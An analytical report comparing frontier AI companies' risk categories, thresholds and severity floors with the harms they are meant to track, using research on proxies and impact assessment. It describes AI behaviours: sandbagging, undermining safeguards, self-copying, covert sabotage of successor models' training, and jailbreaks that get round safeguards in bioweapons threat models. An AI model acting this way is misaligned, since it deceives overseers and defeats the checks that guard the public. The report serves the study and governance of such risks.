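# The gap between AI companies' risk categories and the harms they are meant to track

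## Why do organizations turn harms into categories, and how can the two come apart?

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, use a short list of risk categories to help decide what to build, test and release. A risk category is a named class of possible harm that an organization has agreed to assess and act on. The usual ones are help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattack capability, and the automation of AI research. Each category has a capability threshold, the level of AI ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and evaluations, the tests staff use to judge whether a model has reached that level. Safeguards are measures that lower risk, such as blocking certain requests, monitoring use or protecting the model from theft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy that links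 the company's categories and thresholds to safeguards and decisions.

Harm here means damage that people, groups or environments suffer, whether or not anyone measures it. A death in an epidemic is a harm, but a model's score on a virology test is not. Companies act on the score because it would be too late to act once they could observe the deaths. How well their policies prevent harm therefore depends heavily on how closely such scores track it. Governments and firms faced the same problem long before AI, and most of what scholars know about it comes from studies of forests, roads, rivers and city budgets.

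### What a checkable category is for

In 2016 the city council of Menlo Park, California, had to decide whether to permit a new mixed-use development near the center of town. Residents stood to gain or lose in ways that have no common unit, such as fuller classrooms, busier police and different jobs. City planners hired a consultancy, which converted all these effects into changes in the city's budget by estimating costs and revenues with and without the development. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a study of impact assessment from the New York research institute Data & Society, uses the case to show how a single measure makes unlike things comparable. The council could now weigh schools against policing, but a school that got worse without costing the city more would hardly show up in the estimates.

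Organizations use categories to delegate as well as to compare. The standard term comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who called a thing legible when it is in a form that an organization can record, compare and act on without local knowledge. His example in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), a short version of the argument of his book *Seeing Like a State*, is a road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it goes to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. People in several other towns also call their own roads to Durham the Durham Road. Locals know which road is meant, but an ambulance dispatcher trying to find someone bleeding on "the Durham Road" might not. The state calls the road Route 77 so that a dispatcher who has never been there can send help to the right place. Similarly, AI company executives who are not virologists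 need their virologists' findings in a legible form to act on them.

A threshold also lets an organization commit itself in advance. If staff write down early which test result will hold back a release, they have less room to argue themselves out of it later, when the product is finished and competitors are releasing theirs. A general promise to avoid serious harm doesn't constrain the company in this way, because nobody can tell exactly when the company has broken it.

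Organizations also use categories to convince outsiders. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter traced the appeal of quantified rules to distrust. Experts need a procedure that a hostile reader can check when their judgment alone is not trusted. One of Porter's main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed stricter and more uniform cost-benefit procedures for its water projects largely because railroads, utilities and rival agencies kept challenging its engineers' judgment.

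In Scott's best-known example of the harm this can do, officials in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony came to treat the forest as a yearly revenue from timber. Surveyors sorted the trees into five size classes, estimated the wood in each, and calculated how much the crown could cut every year. The calculation left out the fodder, thatch, fruit, medicinal bark and kindling that villagers relied on, along with nearly all the animals and plants. Foresters then replanted the forest to suit the calculation, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows. For nearly a century yields were steady and costs low. Then the soil that the old forest had built up was exhausted, and growth fell steeply. Nobody had been counting the things that caused the failure, so for most of that century the timber figures would not have shown the problem coming. Scott thought large companies were at least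 as prone to this as states, because for them "simplification must pay".

### Impacts as stand-ins for harm

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) applied this line of thought to software in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*. Legislators, agencies and researchers were then proposing that automated decision systems undergo impact assessments, which are structured studies of a system's likely effects, done before it goes into use. The five researchers compared these proposals with older kinds of assessment, for the environment, human rights, privacy and city finances.

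Their central claim is that an "impact" is a measurable proxy for a harm that is hard to measure. In a longer work published by Data & Society, the same researchers use the example of a hiring algorithm, where the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is that someone unfairly does not get the job.

Their fuller example is polluted water. An environmental assessor estimates how much of a pollutant a waterway will contain if a project goes ahead, and compares that with the level if it does not. The comparison is partly a thought experiment, since the world without the project may never exist. The assessment does not measure what people near the water go through, which includes disease, crops they cannot eat, and the loss of a clean stretch of water they enjoyed. Connecting the pollutant level to these harms takes a chain of experts. A chemist knows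 how a toxin moves through groundwater, a clinician knows what it does to a body, and a developmental psychologist knows how exposed children learn. If one of them is missing, the estimate is still valid, but nobody can tell what that level of pollutant means for a child.

Metcalf and colleagues explain that assessors measure impacts rather than harms because harms depend on the particular circumstances of the people who suffer them, and assessors need something standard enough to compare across cases. Some gap between impacts and harms is therefore unavoidable, and Metcalf and colleagues want to keep it small.

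Metcalf and colleagues also consider who decides what counts as an impact. They take their idea of accountability from the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, who defined it as a relationship between an actor, which has to explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgment and see that consequences follow. A permitting agency is such a forum for an oil company that wants to drill. On this view, a harm becomes an "impact" only once somebody has to answer for it and somebody else is entitled to demand the answer. Which harms are listed depends on who those parties are and which methods they will both accept. The researchers call this co-construction. They accept that impacts are real, since the pollutant is in the water, but argue that people settled on pollutant levels as the measure and could have settled on something else.

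Two things can go wrong. The parties may settle on what the paper calls "organizationally understandable metrics", which suit the people who file and read reports but are far removed from the harms people suffer. Or there may be no real forum, so nobody has to change anything even if the measurement is good. Metcalf and colleagues think the first problem is systematic, because assessors find the harms their tools can detect. Researchers on algorithmic fairness in the US, for instance, have built good tools for detecting disparities between the groups that federal employment law protects, and much weaker ones for everything else. Metcalf and colleagues add, based on studies of pollution in poor and minority neighborhoods, that the people who suffer most tend to have the least say over what counts.

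They also describe a problem they call the assessor's regress. To check whether an assessment has caught the harms that matter, one must know what those harms are, which itself requires an assessment, so there is no final check independent of assessment. In their account, the regress stops when a legitimate forum, drawing on several kinds of expertise and on the people affected, agrees that the coverage is good enough.

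This remedy seems the weakest part of the paper. Metcalf and colleagues give no case in which such a consensus brought the measures closer to the harms, and parties with opposed interests might equally agree on whatever is easiest to count. The diagnosis has more evidence behind it, including one case in which anyone can read the assessment and see what happened to the harm.

### The assessment of Facebook in Myanmar

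In 2018 Facebook commissioned BSR, a nonprofit consultancy on business and human rights, to assess the company's effect on human rights in Myanmar. By then, the army's violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, had driven about 650,000 people into Bangladesh, and a United Nations fact-finding mission had described how Facebook was used to spread hatred of them. BSR worked from May to September, visited Myanmar twice and consulted about 60 people there, in addition to Facebook employees.

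BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) has seven priority groups of rights, including security, privacy and freedom of expression. For each group, BSR considered how many people a problem could affect, how serious it would be for the victims, whether a remedy could restore them to their earlier position, how likely it was in the next five years, how closely Facebook was connected with it, and how much Facebook could do about it. The scheme is careful, but most of the entries under "security" are lapses in moderation, and none consists of people being killed or driven out. The first entry, for example, is that hate speech "may be posted on the Facebook platform, but not discovered and removed".

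Metcalf and colleagues emphasize that the word "genocide" appears twice in the assessment, once about Facebook's removal of military officials from the platform and once about helping victims find a remedy. The refugee crisis that prompted the assessment does not appear at all.

That is accurate but a little harsh on BSR, which stated openly that it was not on a fact-finding mission, referred readers to the UN's report, and rated the security risks as severe, with lives at stake. It also wrote that many of the listed problems had already happened and were still happening. But BSR had chosen to focus on the future, so its tables used past violence, the worst harm in the affair, mainly as evidence for rating how likely future lapses were.

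The case also shows co-construction, because the class BSR chose for Facebook determined what the company owed victims. Under the UN's principles for business and human rights, a company that causes or contributes to a harm should help to remedy it. A company that is merely "linked" to the harm through its products has a weaker duty and need not provide the remedy itself. BSR classed Facebook as "linked" to hate speech and incitement, and accordingly advised it to tell victims about remedies that others might offer. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a critique on a blog for international lawyers, objects that BSR covered the atrocities only cursorily, and points out that the UN's phrase "identify and assess" had become "identify and prioritize". It also wrongly claims that BSR ignored the "linked" class altogether, though BSR's tables use it repeatedly.

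There was not much of a forum either. Facebook paid for the assessment, commented on it before it was final (though BSR kept editorial control), and decided for itself what to do about it. Still, Facebook published the assessment, which companies seldom do. In a statement on preventing misuse of the platform in Myanmar (2018), Alex Warofka of Facebook accepted the finding that before that year "we weren't doing enough". In a later update to its announcement of the assessment (2018), Facebook wrote that it had begun to give international investigators the data it had preserved in 2018, a kind of cooperation BSR had recommended. Metcalf and colleagues credit the assessment, along with public pressure, with the removal of the army chief's account. That seems doubtful, since Facebook removed the account in August, while BSR was still working on the assessment and just as the UN mission released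 its findings.

### What happens to harms without a category

Someone could accept everything so far and still think the critics are making the wrong comparison. In practice, organizations that don't use a poor proxy for a harm often don't look at the harm at all, and they seldom develop a full and sympathetic picture of what people suffer instead.

Two economists made versions of this point in reply to Scott. Donald Boudreaux, in *Promiscuous, Productive Ideas* (2010), granted that standard names and categories destroy useful local knowledge, but argued that they let far more people coordinate. Brad DeLong, in *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010), argued more bluntly that a government that cannot see into a district cannot protect the people there from bandits or the local strongman, though he conceded that a government that sees everything is also dangerous. Even the critics of impact assessment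 need categories, because by their own account a forum and an actor have nothing to argue about until they share an object called an "impact".

In the Gender Shades project, researchers led by Joy Buolamwini measured how often commercial facial recognition systems made mistakes on different groups of faces, and found the highest error rates for women with dark skin. A year later, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji compared the systems they had audited with others they had not. Metcalf and colleagues report that the audited systems were significantly less biased. The comparison covered only a few companies, which may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that publishing a narrow measurement can prompt companies to act when general complaints about fairness had not.

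Metcalf and colleagues warn, by contrast, that an incomplete assessment can look complete, which makes the harms it leaves out easier to ignore. The two camps disagree mainly about whether a category draws attention to a problem or uses up the attention available. This is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between, say, bioweapons and discrimination.

### From harm to decision in five steps

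An AI company goes from a worry to an action in five steps. This example is simplified and does not follow any single company's wording.

1. Harm: people die because someone has deliberately released a pathogen.
2. Threat model, a description of who or what could cause the harm, and by what steps: a small group with some laboratory training lacks the know-how for a few difficult stages, and gets it from an AI model.
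3. Threshold: the level of ability at which a model would give such a group substantial help.
4. Evaluation: staff put expert questions to the model, or compare how well people do at related tasks with it and without it.
5. Decision: the company releases the model, releases it with stronger safeguards, or holds it back.

Each step covers less than the one before. The threat model in this example already leaves out a state weapons program and a laboratory accident, and a set of expert questions doesn't test whether anyone in the group has the manual skill for laboratory work. Much of this narrowing is sensible, since nobody can test for everything, but it can also make a category track the harm less closely. This report distinguishes four ways that can happen. The ordering is the report's own, as the literature has no agreed list.

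A harm may have no category. Data & Society give the example of facial recognition. An accuracy audit can detect that the software misidentifies people, an error that may lead the police to arrest someone innocent. But even if the software works perfectly, people may stay away from a demonstration because they know that the police can identify them. The audit does not measure this harm, and a more accurate system may make it worse.

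A harm may also have a category but fall below its severity floor, the smallest harm that a framework or law counts. If the floor is thousands of deaths, an event that kills fifty people isn't counted, and neither are a hundred such events unless somebody adds them up. Limits on lead exposure worked in a similar way, although they applied to the dose rather than the damage. Regulators treated exposure under the limit as acceptable, but researchers later found that levels once allowed had affected children's thinking and behavior.

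In other cases the category is right but the proxy does not track the harm. Sometimes this is true from the start, which is a problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it claims to. In 2015 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, sought a tool to help its staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The resulting system predicted whether a child would be reported again if staff set the case aside, and whether the child would end up in foster care if they took it up. As Metcalf and colleagues relate, the political scientist Virginia Eubanks pointed out that neither outcome is itself abuse. The first depends on who reports families to the county, and the second on what officials decide. The system never scores a child whom nobody reports, even if that child is in great danger.

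A proxy can also start out reliable and become less so once people treat it as a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. In the 1790s the French government began to tax houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street and which were a good guide to a house's size. Peasants then built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible. The count became a poorer guide to size, and by Scott's account the dark, airless rooms damaged rural people's health for more than a century. A developer who trains a model until it passes a particular safety test runs the same risk, because the score can improve while becoming a poorer guide to the model's safety.

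Finally, the people applying a category may have discretion over whether the threshold has been met. Canada's Treasury Board requires federal agencies to fill in a scored questionnaire before they use an automated decision system, and the score sets the level of risk. The agency that wants the system answers the questions, including whether the stakes of the decisions are very high. The sociologists Lauren Edelman and Shauhin Talesh use the term "legal endogeneity" for a process that can follow from such arrangements, in which an organization subject to a rule gradually comes to define what complying with it means. This can happen without anyone cheating, because "very high" has no fixed meaning and people who have spent a year on a project will tend to interpret it in the project's favor.

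## Which harms do the frameworks of AI companies cover, and how are they chosen?

The frameworks of the leading AI companies overlap a good deal. All six compared here cover AI that helps with chemical or biological weapons, and all six cover AI that escapes human control, AI that speeds up AI research, or both. The companies differ on cyberattacks and manipulation, and on how severe a harm must be to count.

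The six documents are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). OpenAI's is the oldest, but in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

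| Company and date | Categories | Threshold levels | Severity floor | What crossing a threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High, Critical | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | High: tighter security and, for biology and cyber, safeguards against misuse before release. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
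| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known chemical or biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated R&D | One threshold per category | No number; "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Safeguards that Anthropic plans for itself, beside stronger ones that it recommends to the whole industry |
| Google, April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning R&D and misalignment | Critical levels in all four; lower "tracked" levels for CBRN and misalignment | Severe harm at critical levels, significant harm at tracked levels | A review of the remaining risk before release, with a written safety case at critical levels |
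| Meta, April 2026 | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control | Moderate or lower, High, Critical | No number; "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects | High: no release until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. Critical: the same, and development continues only if the risk is acceptable |
| xAI, June 2026 | CBRN; offensive cyber; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Refers to tiers without listing them | Significant or severe outcomes | Release only if xAI judges the risk acceptable, possibly with some features reserved for trusted users |
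| Microsoft, February 2026 | CBRN; offensive cyber; advanced autonomy; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Low to Critical for the first three; none yet for the last two | Threats to national security or to public safety at scale | High or Critical: further review, and safeguards that bring the rating down to Medium or Low before release |

The frameworks are alike partly because the companies borrow from one another. OpenAI credits Meta's earlier framework as one source of its selection rules, and the companies also compare their approaches through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) reported an emerging consensus on three domains: CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behavior.

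### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI has published the most explicit rules for choosing which risks to cover. It calls the capabilities it follows most closely Tracked Categories. Staff measure these before each major release and prepare safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. A capability becomes a Tracked Category only if it creates a risk that passes five tests.

The risk has to be plausible, meaning that someone can trace a causal path from the capability to a severe harm. Helping a novice make a known pathogen easily meets this test, while general unease about powerful AI does not. OpenAI's previous framework had a heading for "unknown unknowns", which the new one omits. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a mostly critical post on an internet forum, welcomes the deletion, arguing that the heading never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

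To be on OpenAI's main list, a risk has to be measurable, which means OpenAI must be able to build or borrow evaluations that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Read literally, this is a demanding standard, because the evaluations must be good proxies for the harm. A capability that might kill a great many people stays off the list until somebody works out how to test for it.

OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological risks in 2025. One reason concerned the danger itself, since a would-be bomb maker needs fissile material and specialized equipment, which a chatbot can't supply. The other was that much of the relevant expertise is classified, which limits how well a company can study the problem outside a classified setting but has no bearing on how many people a bomb would kill.

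There is still a decent argument for the rule. If staff can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, they will either never act on the threshold or act on it whenever someone is nervous. But Metcalf and colleagues complained that assessors tend to find the harms their tools can detect, and this rule makes that tendency part of a company's procedure.

The risk has to be severe, which means at least thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or at least hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The definition does not require all the victims to be harmed in one event.

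OpenAI requires a risk to be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI. This excludes harms that AI increases only slightly. How much it excludes depends on how the outcome is described, because OpenAI lets the comparison include scale, cost and the kind of person responsible. A scam that criminals could have run just as well in 2021 would not count, but it might if AI let them target a thousand times as many people for the same money.

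Last, the harm has to be either felt immediately or impossible to remedy. A gradual decline in people's ability to tell true news from false would probably not meet this criterion, on the theory that society would have time to notice and respond. A slow harm can still qualify if there is no feasible way to stop it, though that may be hard to know in advance.

Meta uses four tests similar to OpenAI's. It has no separate test for measurability, but its requirement for a threat scenario that it can simulate has much the same effect. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms won't meet all four tests, for instance because "they may unfold gradually or be partially remediable", and says it handles those through other safety processes.

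The two companies still have different lists. Meta counts large-scale fraud as a possible catastrophe, including long-running romance and investment scams in which AI would choose the victims, write the messages and launder the money. OpenAI's cyber thresholds cover only breaking into computer systems. I suspect the lists differ mostly because the tests leave a lot of room for judgment, and less because the companies see the facts differently.

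OpenAI's third category, AI self-improvement, points the same way. It is not a harm in the way that an epidemic is. OpenAI worries that research might accelerate so much that new risks appear faster than anyone can handle them, with consequences it describes as hard to predict. Self-improvement used to share a category with a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, which OpenAI kept off the main list because the threat model was not mature enough. OpenAI may have treated the two differently because research speed is easier to measure.

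### Tracked and Research Categories

OpenAI puts capabilities that don't meet the criteria for its first group, but still concern it, in a second group called the Research Categories. The five Research Categories are nuclear and radiological weapons, self-copying, long-range autonomy (carrying out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction), sandbagging (performing differently in a test than in real use) and undermining safeguards.

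For these, OpenAI commits to developing threat models, working on better evaluations and publishing summaries where it can. It sets no thresholds but lists "potential" responses, some of which are linked to the main list. For example, if a model has reached High in a Tracked Category and can also act autonomously over long periods, OpenAI may require a report on the safeguards against the model itself misbehaving.

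The second group is more than a list of capabilities waiting to become Tracked Categories, but its status is uncertain. The forum post says it is unclear whether or when OpenAI will measure these capabilities, and notes that OpenAI promises to publish evaluation results only for Tracked Categories. The post also argues that long-range autonomy may be the capability that determines whether safeguards against a misaligned model apply. If so, the trigger for those safeguards depends on a capability that OpenAI has not committed to testing.

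### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* included persuasion among its tracked categories. OpenAI removed it in the 2025 framework that replaced the beta, saying that persuasion did not fit the new criteria, particularly the definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems around it need solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

The first reason applies the tests, although OpenAI did not estimate how much damage a persuasive model could do. The second reason concerns who can fix a problem, which none of the five tests covers.

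OpenAI gave up the threshold at which a model's persuasive ability could by itself hold back a release. It still addresses persuasion by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying and by investigating influence operations. It has also supported technical standards and state bills on labeling where AI-made content comes from.

Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the new framework, with some praising its clearer categories. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key areas of risk. The forum post, though otherwise critical of OpenAI, accepts the removal of the old category, which concentrated on models that change people's opinions. Its author is somewhat worried about models that deceive and manipulate, but much less about models that change opinions.

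### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, has a table of four abilities or uses of AI that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has not published a list of tests like OpenAI's.

The first row covers known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The second row covers novel weapons. In this scenario, the attacker is a well-funded team that would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world, and the harm is an event at least comparable to COVID-19.

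The third row covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets and some ability to pursue goals covertly. Systems reach the threshold when they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Nobody could observe that change in likelihood directly. Anthropic expects the risk to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors.

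The fourth row is automated R&D. A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is probably part of the reason.

The table in Anthropic's policy has no row for cyberattacks, but the company's June 2026 proposal for regulation names offensive cyber operations as one of four risks that companies should be legally required to test for (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic describes the policy as covering only its most central measures and handles legal duties in separate documents, so the two documents are less inconsistent than they seem. Still, the table is not a full list of what Anthropic considers catastrophic.

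Anthropic also declines to define catastrophe by a number. It uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, for the most severe harms that advanced AI could do, and says it is not adopting any statutory definition. A definition in words avoids an odd cutoff that excludes a disaster with 50 deaths but includes one with 51. However, two careful readers could disagree about whether a disaster that killed ten thousand people would qualify.

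The risk categories and thresholds change often. Anthropic (2026) records in its version history that it added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programs in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, clarified the research threshold in April and revised the threshold for novel weapons in May. It made the May revision "to better track the threat model of concern", and anyone worried that thresholds are poor proxies for harm should want such changes. But frequent revision also makes it harder for outsiders to hold a company to a threshold it set a year earlier.

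### What the law counts

Governments have begun to write similar lists into law, which has already changed the companies' categories. Companies can follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code names four systemic risks: cyber offense, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. *Safety & Security Framework* (2025), a template by the evaluation nonprofit METR that draws mainly on the Code, lists the same four and asks a company to look for further risks specific to its model.

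Manipulation therefore returned to the companies' frameworks. In August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) concentrated on malicious use and loss of control. By June 2026 the framework covered the Code's four risks, and xAI acknowledged the Code as the source of its wording. Microsoft added manipulation and loss of control in February 2026, citing the Code and the new American state laws. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which again includes harmful manipulation and this time defines it to include influence operations and election interference.

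The law got manipulation back onto the companies' lists of risks, although nobody had a test for it. Of the six companies, only Google states a threshold, which is a model able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the expected result. Google labels this exploratory. OpenAI also calls manipulation exploratory, and describes capability tiers for the other three risks but none for this one. It thinks companies can handle manipulation better by monitoring use after release. Microsoft says it is still researching how to evaluate models for it.

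New York and California, by contrast, use numerical thresholds to define catastrophic risk. The New York bill text on the State Senate's website defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon. California's SB 53 uses the same definition, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

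New York's RAISE Act initially set a higher threshold for what it then called "critical harm". When the state enacted the law in December 2025, the threshold was 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Legislators later lowered the number of deaths to fifty in an amendment that brought the act closer to California's. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the same definition as the bill. Legislators made the change so that companies would face one rule instead of two, and they don't seem to have had new evidence that smaller disasters were more likely than they had thought.

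The words "single incident" probably exclude more than the number does. Sixty deaths count if one attack causes them, but not if a model contributes to them one at a time, however clear the pattern.

OpenAI now uses two floors for harm. For legal purposes, the floor is more than fifty deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. For its own framework, it is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars, which is at least forty times the legal floor in casualties and two hundred times in money. The lower floor might imply lower capability thresholds, since a model presumably needs less ability to help kill fifty people than five thousand.

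In the legal document, the middle tier for chemical and biological weapons repeats the High threshold of the 2025 framework almost word for word, and the top tier matches Critical. The cyber tiers are nearly as close. The similarity may be defensible, because a novice who can make a known pathogen at all could kill fifty people or many thousands, depending on luck and the pathogen. But it suggests that the severity floor mainly determines which subjects get a category, and has little effect on where the threshold is set within each category.

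### The case for a short list

The companies consistently say they leave out so many harms to focus on the most serious ones. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many harms below the bar. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the measures that matter most for addressing catastrophic risk, and refers readers to its usage rules and its research on societal impacts for the rest. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced an earlier version of its framework, it said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance.

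I find this argument stronger than critics usually allow. Crossing a threshold is meant to have serious consequences, such as delaying a product or, at the top level, stopping development. If a company attached those consequences to biased answers or bad medical advice, almost every model would cross some threshold, and managers would soon find ways to weaken the consequences. Few people can judge a virology test, and other work would leave them less time for it.

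Microsoft's framework excludes risks that depend heavily on how and where people use a model, and on laws and norms that vary by region. The company handles those risks in its wider governance program. This is sensible if the aim is to test a model before release, since such harms don't show up in the model alone. Metcalf and colleagues gave the same reason for the gap between impacts and harms.

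The argument assumes that the other processes work, and the companies publish much less about when those would stop a release. Google made a partial concession in its latest revision, in April 2026, when it added lower, "tracked" levels, one of which covers CBRN attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. Evidently Google came to think that its bar had left out something it wanted to manage, so it included it with lighter requirements. Lower levels could be added for other categories too, and Google says it may do so.

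### What outside reviewers found

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) uses a panel of reviewers to grade companies on six domains of safety practice. Anthropic got the highest overall grade and led in five domains. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, because of its broader set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral received failing grades.

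These grades are for safety practice in general, so they are weak evidence about which harms a framework should cover, but they give some reason not to judge a company by the length of its list. xAI names four risk domains, including two that Anthropic's table lacks, yet its grade was far below Anthropic's. The comparison is a little unfair, since xAI's current framework took effect only on June 30 and the reviewers may not have taken it into account. The forum post on OpenAI makes a similar point about a single category. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is help that enables novices to create known threats, but according to the post, it is unclear whether that means one novice in ten thousand or all of them.

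The reviewers flagged the industry's turn toward military uses of AI as an emerging source of present harm, but none of the six companies has a risk category for military use. Meta comes closest, with a scenario in which AI directs swarms of commercial drones to injure or kill people, but it lists this among the outcomes it is still researching.

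## What does a threshold for help with chemical or biological weapons measure?

All six companies cover help with chemical or biological weapons because they fear a deliberate attack that kills a great many people. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic illustrates the possible scale with the estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths from COVID-19. Terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons only rarely and with limited casualties, so companies have no data on attacks on the scale they most want to prevent.

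Although the category covers chemical weapons, companies concentrate on biological ones even before they write a threshold. Anthropic reasons that a chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to reach catastrophic levels, which would give the authorities chances to notice. OpenAI also considers biological threats potentially more severe, so it prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as indicators for the whole category. In principle, a model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology could stay below OpenAI's threshold.

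### The novice and the expert team

The companies' threat models cover two kinds of attacker. One is a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon. The other is an expert team that can already do much of the work and wants to develop a new and worse weapon. Potential attackers include far more novices than expert teams, but a novice is much less likely to succeed.

Anthropic also assumes that a novice's work would take months and require asking a model dozens of questions spread over weeks. It therefore worries most about jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) that work reliably on many different questions. Anthropic concedes that someone might instead get a detailed plan in one sitting and carry it out without further help, and says it would then have less confidence in its safeguards.

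The companies summarize these scenarios in thresholds of a sentence or two. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help" novices. Neither company's policy attaches a number to "meaningful" or "significantly".

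OpenAI's choice of a past year for the comparison matters because a new model would seem to add almost nothing if it were compared with everything already on the market, including rival models of nearly the same ability. A long series of such models could then add a great deal of risk without any of them crossing the threshold.

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift is how much more likely people are to succeed at a task with an AI model than without it. If the chance of success is p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, uplift can be stated as the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀. Companies and researchers often report the ratio, which can mislead if p₀ is unknown.

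In a hypothetical example, a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.02%, and an expert team's from 20% to 40%. The ratio is 2 in both cases, but the difference is 0.01 percentage points for the novice and 20 points for the team, which is 2,000 times as much. On average, the model's help would lead to two extra successes in 10 attempts by expert teams, but novices would need 20,000 attempts to gain two.

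The expected added harm from a model is roughly:

number of attempts × (p₁ − p₀) × severity of a successful attack

This calculation assumes that the model changes only the chance of success, and even then a test can cover little of the harm. The model might also lead more people to attempt an attack, or make a successful attack deadlier. In either case, the added harm is the whole product with the model minus the whole product without it.

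| Factor | What a company would need to know | What its tests provide |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | How many people or groups will try | Nothing |
| Change in the chance of success | How often real attempts would succeed with and without the model | A stand-in: scores or success rates on safer tasks |
| Severity | How many people a successful attack would harm | Nothing; the threat model assumes a figure or a range |

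Companies can learn a little about attempts to build these weapons by monitoring how people use their products. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's findings before their release, described the users as state-sponsored weapons developers, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Earlier examples of biological misuse had mostly come from research settings. If Weber is right, at least some of the people trying are closer to the expert team than to the novice, so the same ratio of uplift would add more harm. However, a company knows only about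 the attempts it detects on its own service.

### Anthropic's trial and the "cannot rule out" rule

In 2025 Anthropic ran a trial to measure how much its models help people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan. A control group could use the internet but no Anthropic model, while other participants had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

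The control group scored 25%. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.70 times as much, and those with the more capable Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the threshold for its stronger ASL-3 safeguards, so Opus 4 fell below it. Anthropic's summary doesn't give the number of participants, but it gives a margin of plus or minus 13 points for the Opus 4 score. With the control score held at 25%, the ratio could be from 2.0 to 3.0, a range that includes the threshold.

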